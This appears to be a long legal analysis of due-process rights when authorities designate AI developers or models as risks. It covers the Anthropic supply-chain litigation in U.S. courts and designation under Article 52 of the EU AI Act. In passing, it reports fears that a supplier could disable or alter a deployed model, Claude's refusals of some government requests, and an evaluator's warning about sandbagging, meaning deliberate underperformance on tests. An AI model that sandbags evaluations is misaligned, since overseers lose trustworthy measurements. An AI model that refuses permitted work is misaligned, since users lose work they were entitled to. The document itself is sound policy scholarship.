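| Steps inside the government | Consult procurement officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers; make the same written findings |
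| Notice to the supplier | No duty to give any | Before the decision, with 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

All of the safeguards in Section 3252 are internal to the government. Judge Lin thought Congress probably left out the usual procedures for excluding a contractor because it had foreign saboteurs in mind, who mostly have no due process rights and would rarely use them. Defense regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute lets the Secretary limit what the department discloses, but not control other agencies' purchases or stop military contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated business. The government conceded in court that the part of Hegseth's post about contractors had no statutory basis.

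Section 4713 is much closer to what the D.C. Circuit has required in its due-process cases. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* normally requires the agency to obtain the joint recommendation and then notify the supplier before deciding. If the head of the agency determines that an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency may temporarily delay the notice, but it must give the notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. Hegseth used this exception. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, called the statute "rarely used" and pointed out that the department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

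### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Judge Lin held that Anthropic had a protected interest under the stigma-plus test. The designation labeled the company an adversary of the United States, and the orders took away its right to compete for government work on equal terms. The government argued that the label had done no harm, citing reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been blocking the orders since March. Having found a liberty interest, she did not decide whether Anthropic had also lost property.

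She then looked for an emergency that could justify acting without a prior hearing. The standard example is a freeze on the funds of a suspected terrorist group, which could move its money if warned. She found no comparable emergency. The Pentagon decides when a new version of Claude goes into its systems, so it had plenty of time to send a letter about its fears over future versions and wait for a reply. Secrecy didn't prevent prior notice either, since the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket.

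The part of the ruling most useful for other AI cases concerns a technical mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work explained in sworn statements that a deployed model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military types into it. To change the model, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

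The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might slip something harmful into a later version. Lin concluded that the company could "readily" have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had shown it the memo. Two under secretaries, the department's chief information officer and the Secretary had all missed the mistake.

Judge Lin also found that the department had broken its own rules. Michael had written the risk assessment, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. This meant that the official bargaining with Anthropic also judged how dangerous the company was. Michael said that a 2025 reorganization had moved responsibility for AI risk to the research and engineering office, but nobody had amended the regulations. The department had not seriously studied lesser measures either.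 Hegseth asserted in his determination that none was reasonably available, but nothing in the record discussed any. His letters to congressional committees also lacked this discussion, which the statute requires. One obvious option was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with that.

The government argued that these errors were harmless. Lin disagreed, relying on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. She wrote that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had had better information, despite his commitment to the decision.

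She ruled for Anthropic on the substance as well. She read Section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, which does not include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's challenges to the exclusion under section 4713. The due-process claim failed because the department had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. Any breach of the statute's procedure was harmless because Anthropic had by then been heard and had failed to change the outcome.

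On the substance, the majority found ample support for the department's view of the risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. The First Amendment claim failed because, in the majority's view, the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions about regulation.

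The D.C. Circuit's decision depended heavily on the meaning of "supply chain risk." Section 4713 refers to the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its use. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly to operate or control with skill, and "deny" to mean to decline to allow. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk even if it acts openly and has no bad motive.

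Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the statute to target hostile actors who subvert products by deception, and that Anthropic was not one. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* misstates her dissent as putting Anthropic within the statute's definition.) According to CCIA, the dissent dealt entirely with this definition. The 2–1 split was therefore not over procedure. Henderson did not need to reach the due-process claim because, in her view, the department had no power to exclude Anthropic even after a perfect hearing.

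The two courts also read some of the same events differently. In 2025 Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and that nobody at the agency seemed to think the company had acted in bad faith. The D.C. Circuit majority treated refusals to government users as evidence of the risk. Lin described the episode involving the overseas operation as one executive asking a question, after which Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection. The majority stressed the uncertainty that the dispute had caused.

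### The best case for each side

The government's best argument is that a military buyer has to rely on a system nobody fully understands, built by a company that deliberately shapes what the system will refuse to do. That company has announced that it objects to some lawful military uses, and it will train every future version. The argument does not depend on the company having a back door into deployed models. At the argument in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026) made the same case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

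The government can argue that the procedure was fair because Anthropic had warning. The two sides had argued about the restrictions for months, and three days before imposing the penalty, Hegseth told the company's leaders in person what it would be. Anthropic then received the reasons and had weeks to answer them. The government can also argue that an earlier letter would have changed nothing if the risk lay in restrictions that the company openly admitted and refused to drop.

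Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon's ultimatum did not notify it of the allegations it needed to answer. Anthropic knew what the Pentagon wanted it to sign, but not that officials believed it could switch off Claude during a battle, so it could not tell them that this was false. Judge Lin drew this distinction between knowing the demand and knowing the allegations, and *Ralls* rests on it too.

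The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with what officials did. They required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. They had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated the company as essential to national defense, and they kept negotiating a new contract after designating it. The department's records contain no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the week of the ultimatum. If the military needed time to replace Claude and each new contract in the meantime would deepen its dependence, that would justify a pause on new contracts, but it would not explain why the department could not send a four-page memo to Anthropic and wait a week.

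Anthropic therefore has the stronger argument on urgency. The arguments are more evenly balanced on whether an earlier hearing would have mattered, which depends on what legally counts as a risk.

### How much the statutes explain

Differences in the statutes' wording explain much of the disagreement about substance. Section 3252 requires an "adversary," while section 4713 covers "any person." Section 3252 ends its list of harmful acts with "otherwise subvert," while section 4713 uses the more neutral "otherwise manipulate." A judge could reasonably find that Anthropic met the definition in section 4713 but not the older one in section 3252. But the wording does not require that result, since Judge Henderson read section 4713 much as Judge Lin had read section 3252.

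The courts were also reviewing different sets of orders. Lin reviewed the President's instruction to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, neither of which offered the company a hearing inside the government, even afterward. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, under a statute that provides for a hearing afterward in urgent cases. A smaller loss generally calls for less process, and a late hearing seems less improvised when the statute provides for it.

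Even so, differences between the statutes do not explain the disagreement over due process. Lin held that the section 3252 designation was unconstitutional on its own, and the department had designated Anthropic under both sections 3252 and 4713 on the same day and without warning. Congress cannot lower the constitutional minimum by writing an exception for urgency. Such an exception can only cover situations in which the Constitution would allow a delay anyway, and a court must still check that the situation was real. Lin found no emergency, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that hearing the company promptly after the designation was enough.

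The definition of the risk also affects how useful a hearing is, because it determines which facts are in dispute. If the law is about covert sabotage, the central question is what Anthropic can technically do to a deployed model. The department got that wrong, so a hearing would have been valuable. If the law covers any supplier that can and will enforce limits on its product, both sides already agreed on the decisive facts, and a hearing could have corrected little. A hearing therefore becomes less useful to the company as a legislature or court broadens the definition.

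A capability designation would usually resemble Lin's version of the dispute, because whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a factual question, and the developer will often contest how the agency tested it. A designation could resemble the D.C. Circuit's version if the statute's trigger were something the developer admits, such as having trained the model to write working attack code.

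### How the ruling fits with *Hesai*

The D.C. Circuit decided *Hesai* on August 18 and *Anthropic* 38 days later. One three-judge panel cannot overrule another, so both decisions stand as precedent and lawyers will have to read them together.

The cases can be reconciled partly by urgency. Section 4713 requires a determination of urgency, and in the spring of 2026 the country was in an active military conflict. The law under which the Pentagon listed Hesai has no comparable provision. But this distinction works only if courts examine the basis for the official's determination. Otherwise, an agency could use boilerplate to show the "particularized" need that *Hesai* requires.

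The quality of the later hearing is a firmer distinction between the two cases. Unlike Hesai, which never got to answer the final grounds against it, Anthropic could address the actual case against it in its reply. It had the department's reasons and supporting material from March 19, and the department did not refuse to reconsider until June 3. But the government's reasons changed during the litigation. According to Judge Lin, Michael still warned in a declaration signed on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, while a declaration signed a week later covered only the risk in future versions. A company that answers the first theory is in much the same position as Hesai if the agency then relies on the second.

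The cases are hardest to reconcile on harmless error. Under *Hesai*, the lack of a hearing can't be excused as harmless if there is any uncertainty about what the hearing would have changed. In *Anthropic*, the majority inferred that an earlier hearing would have failed because the later one did. This inference has some basis, since the company's arguments and the officials' reaction were known in *Anthropic*, while the trial judge in *Hesai* had to guess at both. But it assumes that officials are as open to persuasion after a decision as before it, and Hegseth had said publicly that this decision was final.

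### Whether a later hearing can cure a missing earlier one

Both courts accept that officials can hold a hearing after acting instead of before if they could not wait. The case is harder when officials had time to hold the hearing first but did not.

The cure that the D.C. Circuit recalled in *People's Mojahedin* was an entirely new decision, made after a hearing. A request to reconsider is weaker because the company has to persuade officials to reverse a decision they have already announced, defended in court and acted on, and agreeing would mean admitting a mistake.

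The delay is also a problem, because Anthropic waited 91 days between the notice and the refusal with the exclusion in force. Some of the damage done in such a period is permanent, and a later hearing can at best stop it from growing. Before Judge Lin's injunction, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude with a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. These losses came from all the February and March orders together, and nobody has separated out the share due to section 4713.

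If courts treat a failed appeal as proof that the missing hearing was harmless, an agency also loses nothing by skipping the hearing. It can impose the designation, hear objections for three months and then refuse to change its decision. The ordinary sequence in section 4713, which allows thirty days for a reply, would then be optional in practice. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not quite go this far, since it found the later opportunity fair, but it gives agencies a reason to skip the hearing.

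The government can reasonably answer that sending a case back for a hearing that has in substance already taken place wastes time and may gain the company only a second refusal. This argument is most convincing when both sides agree on the facts and dispute only policy, and least convincing when the agency has misunderstood the technology, because an early reply from the company might then have stopped the designation before anyone had staked their reputation on it.

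Suppose an agency finds that a new model can break into hospital networks and, citing urgency, bars its sale the same day. Two days later it sends the developer the test results, and within a week of the ban the developer shows that the testers used an unreleased version without the usual filters. If officials who had no part in the original finding review the reply and decide again within days, a court could fairly find that this cured the lack of advance notice. If the team that ran the test instead takes months to confirm its own result, the developer should have a strong claim under *Hesai*. It might still lose under *Anthropic* if a court accepted the urgency and thought the later procedure fair.

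### What may still change

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant few requests for rehearing.

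The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal covers only the temporary injunction, so the government would have to file a separate appeal to overturn the August judgment.

A win for Anthropic in the full D.C. Circuit might not settle the procedural dispute. Much of the criticism of the panel concerns the definition of supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, for example, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. If the full court agreed with Judge Henderson about the definition, it could set the exclusion aside without deciding whether the department should have heard Anthropic first.

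## European Union: how a model is designated and when its developer is heard

In the European Union, a developer can claim a right to be heard without first showing that it had lost a protected interest, as Hesai and Anthropic had to. But the AI Act contains little procedure for using that right when the European Commission designates a model. Article 52 expressly lets the provider make its case at two points, in its own notification and in a request for reassessment at least six months after a designation. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text, which marks amended passages, shows no changes to Article 52.

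### Notification

The procedure normally starts when the provider notifies the Commission. The provider must do this without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model has high-impact capabilities or once it becomes known that the model will have them. Because a company can estimate the training compute in advance, the two weeks will often begin before there is a model to test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes the duty as applying while the provider is developing the model.

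The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this includes the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The compute presumption is the easiest trigger to apply, but the underlying condition in the European Commission's *Article 51* is that the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Under that wording, a provider should also notify the Commission if its model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations but matches the best models on benchmarks, although the article doesn't specify which benchmarks or scores count.

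Article 52 does not require the Commission to reply to a notification, or even to acknowledge it.

### Arguments against classification

A provider that wants to contest the classification must do so in the notification itself. Article 52(2) lets it submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proving that the risk is absent. A company training a video generator with 2 × 10^25 operations might show that the model cannot write code or answer questions about chemistry, and that nearly all the compute goes into learning how moving things look. It would still have to address the risk of deception, since convincing fake video can spread widely.

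The provider's case is harder to make if the two weeks begin before training ends, because it has no finished model to test and must argue from its smaller models, its training data and its design. The guidelines allow for this. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, along with anything else that influences "achieved or expected capabilities." Other things being equal, a provider 5 percent over the threshold has a better chance than one ten times over it.

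Article 52 has no rule for test results that arrive later, once the model exists. The Commission should probably accept them anyway, because EU case law requires it to examine all relevant aspects of a case.

If the Commission finds the arguments unconvincing, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk. Article 52(3) sets no deadline for this decision and does not require the Commission to send the provider its objections first. As Orrick reads the guidelines, the model then counts as having had systemic risk since it met the statutory conditions, which may be long before the rejection. A provider that put off its safety tests and incident reports while it waited could discover that it had been in breach for months. It is prudent to comply while arguing, but the provider then does much of the work that winning would have spared it.

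The article does not cover acceptance. Presumably the model then stays outside the class, but a provider would be wise to ask for written confirmation, which customers and later officials may want to see.

### Designation by the Commission

The last sentence of Article 52(1) also lets the Commission designate a model that presents systemic risks if the provider has not notified the Commission. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a law firm's copy of the explanatory text, covers both models the Commission had not known about and models whose provider failed to notify it.

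A provider that did not notify the Commission may have acted in good faith. It might have calculated 9 × 10^24 operations, while the Commission counts some earlier training that the provider left out and arrives at 1.2 × 10^25. Read literally, Article 52(2) gives this provider no chance to argue that its model is harmless, because those arguments must accompany a notification.

Article 52(4) gives the Commission a broader power to designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the scientific panel, even if the model never reached the compute threshold. The panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts, had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) came out at the end of July.

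Under this power, the Commission itself must establish that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, in light of the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the model's size, training data, training compute (which the Commission may express through estimated cost, time or energy use), kinds of input and output, test results and business users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so a high figure on one criterion should not be enough for designation.

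These criteria give a provider much to dispute. The provider knows the parameters and compute of its closed model, which outsiders can only estimate. It can also dispute how much weight a benchmark deserves, or whether testers gave the model tools that customers never get. Since an equivalent "impact" is enough, the Commission might designate a model of ordinary ability because many businesses rely on it. The provider would then need evidence about its customers, and test scores would hardly matter.

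Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, an alert from the panel must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and identify the provider's point of contact. The article does not require anyone to use that contact, send the provider the alert or wait for the provider to respond.

Article 52(4) mentions alerts about a "concrete identifiable risk," although a separate kind of alert exists for models that the panel suspects of meeting the conditions for classification. This looks like a cross-reference error, because Recital 113 describes alerts as a way to find models to classify. It should rarely matter, since the Commission can read any alert and then act on its own initiative.

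Under either power, Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to warn the provider that it is considering a designation. If no other law applied, the decision could be the first document the provider received.

### Reassessment

A provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Article 52(4) once six months have passed. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the designation. If it reassesses the designation and keeps it, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

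This works reasonably well when circumstances change. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so a model that was near the frontier in 2026 may be unremarkable two years later. A provider might also have removed the tools that made its model dangerous.

Reassessment does not work for correcting mistakes in the original designation, because it requires new reasons. If the Commission's testers marked a harmless laboratory protocol as dangerous, that error already existed on the day of the decision. A provider that found the error later could argue that its discovery is new, but the wording weighs against this argument. Anthropic, by contrast, could use its request for reconsideration to challenge the Pentagon's original reasoning. The hearing before designation is therefore more important for a European provider, which could not count on reassessment to raise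 errors it had missed the chance to contest.

The right to ask for reassessment also covers only designations under paragraph 4. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose arguments the Commission rejected, or whose model it designated under paragraph 1 because the provider had not notified the Commission. The reason for this difference is not obvious, since a model that once passed the compute threshold falls behind the frontier like any other. The Commission might still agree to reassess such a model.

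### The public list and the record so far

Article 52 gives the provider no express right to see its entry in the Commission's public list before publication, although the provider might want to check that the entry does not reveal, for instance, the model's size.

No Commission designation, rejection of a provider's arguments or list of models with systemic risk appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission's July announcement named no designated model. The Commission could have rejected a provider's arguments privately, because Article 52 does not require it to announce a rejection, but the model would then belong on the list.

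The systemic-risk class is nevertheless in use. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The most likely explanation for the lack of designations is that the largest developers pass 10^25 operations by a wide margin and have little to gain by denying it. The first real dispute may well come from a smaller company with an efficient model, or from one whose compute the Commission counts differently.

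### What the 2026 procedural regulation leaves out

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July and in force since August 10, sets detailed procedural rules under the AI Act. The rules cover evaluations, in which officials or outside experts examine a model, and proceedings that may end in a fine, but they do not cover designation. The table adds what the Act itself provides.

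| | Evaluation (Article 92) | Fine (Article 101) | Designation on the Commission's initiative (Article 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must send first | A reasoned request for access | Preliminary findings | Nothing |
| What the provider may answer | Objections to outside experts | Written observations of up to 50 pages, plus evidence | No provision before the decision |
| Time to answer | No fixed period | At least 21 days | No provision |
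| Access to the Commission's file | No provision | On request, after the preliminary findings | No provision |

The gap comes from the Act itself. The Commission based the regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it write rules for evaluations and for fines. Article 52 lets it amend the criteria in Annex XIII but does not give it a similar power to set a procedure for applying them.

Designation makes the extra duties apply to a model below the threshold, even if legislators perhaps saw it as a mild step compared with a fine. A provider can later be fined for breaching those duties, and by then it may be too late to contest the model's classification. The rules on fines have also become more generous to providers, while those on designation still contain no comparable provisions. A March draft allowed a minimum of 14 days for written observations on fines, according to CMS's *European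 Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final text allows 21.

Two provisions at the end of the regulation may still help a provider facing designation, because their wording covers time limits under the whole AI Act. Article 12 starts a period on the working day after the event, so if a model passed the threshold on a Friday, the two weeks for notification would begin on Monday. Article 13 requires the Commission, whenever it sets a deadline under the Act, to consider whether people can exercise their right to be heard. It also lets the Commission extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives reasons. If the Commission invited comments on a proposed designation, a provider could rely on Article 13 to ask for more time, though the Commission could answer that Article 1 confines the regulation to evaluations and fines. Article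 13 would not help with the two weeks for notification, because the Act itself sets that limit.

### Does Article 94 require a hearing?

Article 94 is the Act's best candidate for filling the gap. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that this one-sentence provision applies Article 18 of an EU law on product checks to providers of general-purpose AI models, with the necessary adaptations. It does not affect more specific procedural rights in the Act.

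Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) was written for manufacturers and sellers whose products a national authority wants to restrict or take off the market. The authority must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before it takes a measure. Its decision must state the exact grounds, and it must tell the company how to challenge the decision and by when. If the matter is too urgent for a prior hearing, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

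No court appears to have decided whether these rights apply to a designation, but the wording supports a provider's claim to them. Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order," and a designation is a decision. Article 94 calls for the rights to be adapted, so the Commission can take the place of national inspectors, who do not designate AI models.

The Commission's best reply is that Article 94 is in a section on supervision, investigation and enforcement, while Article 52 is in another chapter, under classification rules. Article 90 also refers to measures "according to Articles 91 to 94," which suggests that Article 94 is one of the enforcement provisions. On this view, a designation only puts a model in a legal category, whereas Article 18 protects companies from orders to fix or withdraw a product.

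The provider's reading is somewhat stronger. The drafters could expressly limit a rule to the enforcement section, as they did in Article 90 by referring to powers "laid down in this Section." Article 94 gives the rights to providers without any such limit. The Commission might also argue that the more specific rights in Article 52 displace the general ones. But "without prejudice" normally preserves specific rights without taking others away, and Article 52(4) gives the provider no pre-decision right that could displace the general ones.

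The Commission can avoid the dispute by giving every provider the 10 working days, and it would lose little by doing so. Urgency would seldom be a good reason to refuse, since a designation adds duties but does not itself take a model off the market. In a real emergency, the Commission can act faster under the 2026 regulation, which says it may order interim measures on a preliminary finding of an infringement, before opening proceedings for a fine. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

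### The right to be heard and the Munich microscope

Even if Article 94 does not apply, the Commission still has to hear the provider under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. *The Right to Be Heard in the European Union* (Beqiraj, 2016) explains that the Charter right covers individual measures that would adversely affect someone. A designation under Article 52(4) fits this description well, because Recital 111 calls such designations "individual decisions" and they impose costly duties on one company. The Charter sets no minimum number of days, so the main practical advantage of Article 94 for a provider would be its fixed period.

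The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991) shows most clearly what this right requires in a technical case. The Technical University of Munich had imported a Japanese electron microscope, the JEOL JSM-35 C, for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a manufacturer in the European Community made one of equivalent scientific value. The customs office let the microscope in duty-free but later demanded 31,110 German marks. In 1983 the Commission decided that a Philips model was equivalent, and the university lost its exemption.

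The Commission had consulted a group of experts and admitted that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information about the instruments. The Court accepted that the Commission needs discretion in complex technical matters, but concluded that this discretion makes procedural guarantees "of even more fundamental importance," because without them a court cannot check whether the facts supported the decision.

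The Court declared the Commission's decision invalid because of three errors. Neither the minutes of the expert group's meeting nor the court hearing showed that the group's members knew the relevant sciences or had taken advice from people who did. The university had no opportunity to explain its needs to the group or comment on the information the group had. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

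The ruling on the hearing matters most for Article 52. The customs regulation did not provide for hearing the importer, but the Court required a hearing anyway. The lack of a hearing clause in Article 52(4) therefore does not excuse the Commission from hearing the developer. According to the judgment, the person concerned must be able to present its case "during the actual procedure before the Commission" and, where necessary, comment on the documents that the Commission took into account. Allowing the developer to request reassessment six months after designation would therefore be too late.

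The Court also noted that the university knew best which technical features its research required. A developer is similarly well placed to explain its model's technical features. It has a stronger incentive than the university did to present the facts selectively, so the Commission has reason to check what the developer submits, but it should still hear the developer before deciding.

When the Commission rejects a provider's arguments under Article 52(3), it could say that it has already heard the provider, because the provider submitted those arguments with its notification. That is mostly right if the decision rests on what the provider submitted. But if the Commission relies on its own tests or on an opinion from the scientific panel, the provider has not yet been able to respond to that evidence. Under the Munich judgment, the provider should then get another chance to comment, at least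 on the evidence that affects the decision.

The judgment also affects who assesses the model. A computer scientist can count how many of a model's answers match an answer key, but it takes a virologist to judge whether the key is right and whether the procedure would work in a laboratory. If the Commission simply adopted an alert about biological weapons from members of the panel who work on machine learning, it would repeat the mistake of 1983. It has more help now, including the AI Office's technical staff, whose independent work might make up for a weakness in the panel. Because the Court looked for expertise in the minutes, the Commission would be wise to record who assessed which part of the evidence.

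### The developer's part in an evaluation

The evidence for a designation may come from an evaluation under Article 92, where the provider's rights are clearer. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks of models already in the systemic-risk class.

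The second purpose does not cover a model whose status is still in doubt. But the Commission could check whether the provider had broken its obligation under the Act to notify. If the panel issues an alert, Article 90 also lets the Commission use its enforcement powers to assess whether the model belongs in the class. An evaluation on either ground could become the basis for a designation.

The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may then start a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. A provider should welcome this dialogue because it can use it to correct a misunderstanding before anyone designs a test around it. The formal request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

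Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission may ask for access to the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can set minimum speeds, since a slow connection could make a large test impracticable. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means and conditions. A provider that thinks the demand is excessive can therefore compare it with the stated purpose. For example, an evaluation of what ordinary users can get a chatbot to produce would not obviously require a copy of the weights.

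The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the questions might train its next model to pass them, and logs of a weapons test would leave dangerous text on the provider's servers. But without logs, the provider lacks its own record of the prompts, settings and answers, and might never learn of a problem such as a server error that cut half the answers short.

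Switching off logs is also hard to reconcile with the duty to protect a model with systemic risk against theft, because a record of who has accessed the weights is a basic security measure. Since the regulation allows only what is necessary, a provider could offer to log connections and file transfers without recording prompts or answers. The final text is milder than the draft, which would have let the Commission order providers to remove logging measures as well as disable them, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

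The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The field is small and many of the best testers have worked for the leading laboratories, so a well-qualified expert may have spent last year testing a competitor's models and have a reason to please that competitor.

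A provider may send the Commission reasoned observations if it thinks an expert fails the Act's criteria. These include independence and expertise in AI, but not expertise in other fields, so the Munich judgment may require more than the criteria do when a test concerns biology. The objection is also weak because the regulation does not expressly require the Commission to name the expert before the work begins, and an objection does not suspend the evaluation. The Commission may remove the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the criteria are not met, but it does not have to. A provider should raise any doubts at once and in writing, so that nobody can later say it accepted the expert.

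These specific rights end after the tests. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's chapter on evaluations entitles the provider to see the results or comment on them. The Commission must send preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, but before a designation the provider has to rely on the Charter, the Munich judgment and perhaps Article 94 for a chance to reply.

The results could also lead to harsher measures. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

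The AI Office is considering evaluations in which outside experts would work inside a company for an extended period, with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. The call includes questions about how to resolve disputes over the scope of such an evaluation and when a provider may redact or delay the evaluators' report.

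## Getting access to the evidence behind a designation

A developer has to see the evidence behind a finding to answer it properly, and much of it belongs to somebody else. Some may be classified or dangerous to release, but most will be ordinary confidential documents such as test reports, tables of scores and expert memos. Competition and trade lawyers have handled such documents for decades. A common compromise is restricted disclosure, which lets a company's outside lawyers and experts read a document if they promise to keep its contents from the company.

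### What a capability finding rests on

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who can claim confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own test reports | The developer, with copies at the authority | The developer, against rivals and the public |
| Official evaluations | The authority or the experts it hired | The authority, for its questions and methods; the developer, for details of its model |
| Outside evaluators' results | The evaluator, and often the developer that commissioned the work | The evaluator, for its test sets; the developer, under its contract |
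| Rivals' data | The rival, with copies at the authority | The rival |
| Expert opinions | The authority | The authority, for internal advice; companies whose data the experts used |

A developer already has its own reports, but it needs to know which results the authority relied on and how it interpreted them. The developer risks a fine if it withholds its least favorable reports when the Commission asks for them, because the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers. After an official evaluation, the authority may have the only full record, since the Commission can require the provider to turn off logging.

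Outside evaluators often attach warnings to their scores. When METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model) and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cited this as a reason to give the Commission deeper access to models. A developer also has reason to ask for the evaluator's full report, because a designation may quote a score without its caveats. Evidence of sandbagging would not help a developer resist designation, since sandbagging makes the score too low, but other gaps in an evaluator's knowledge could make it too high.

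The authority needs to check rivals' data carefully because a rival may profit if the authority burdens its competitor. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the Commission about its provider. Uuk wanted the Commission to keep these businesses' names confidential, since a provider could retaliate by degrading their access or charging them more. The final regulation has no express rule on this, so a complainant would have to argue that the general protection for confidential information covers its name.

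### File access when the Commission proposes a fine

Articles 7 to 9 of the European Commission's 2026 procedural regulation apply only to fines, but they are the best guide to how the Commission might handle the evidence in a designation.

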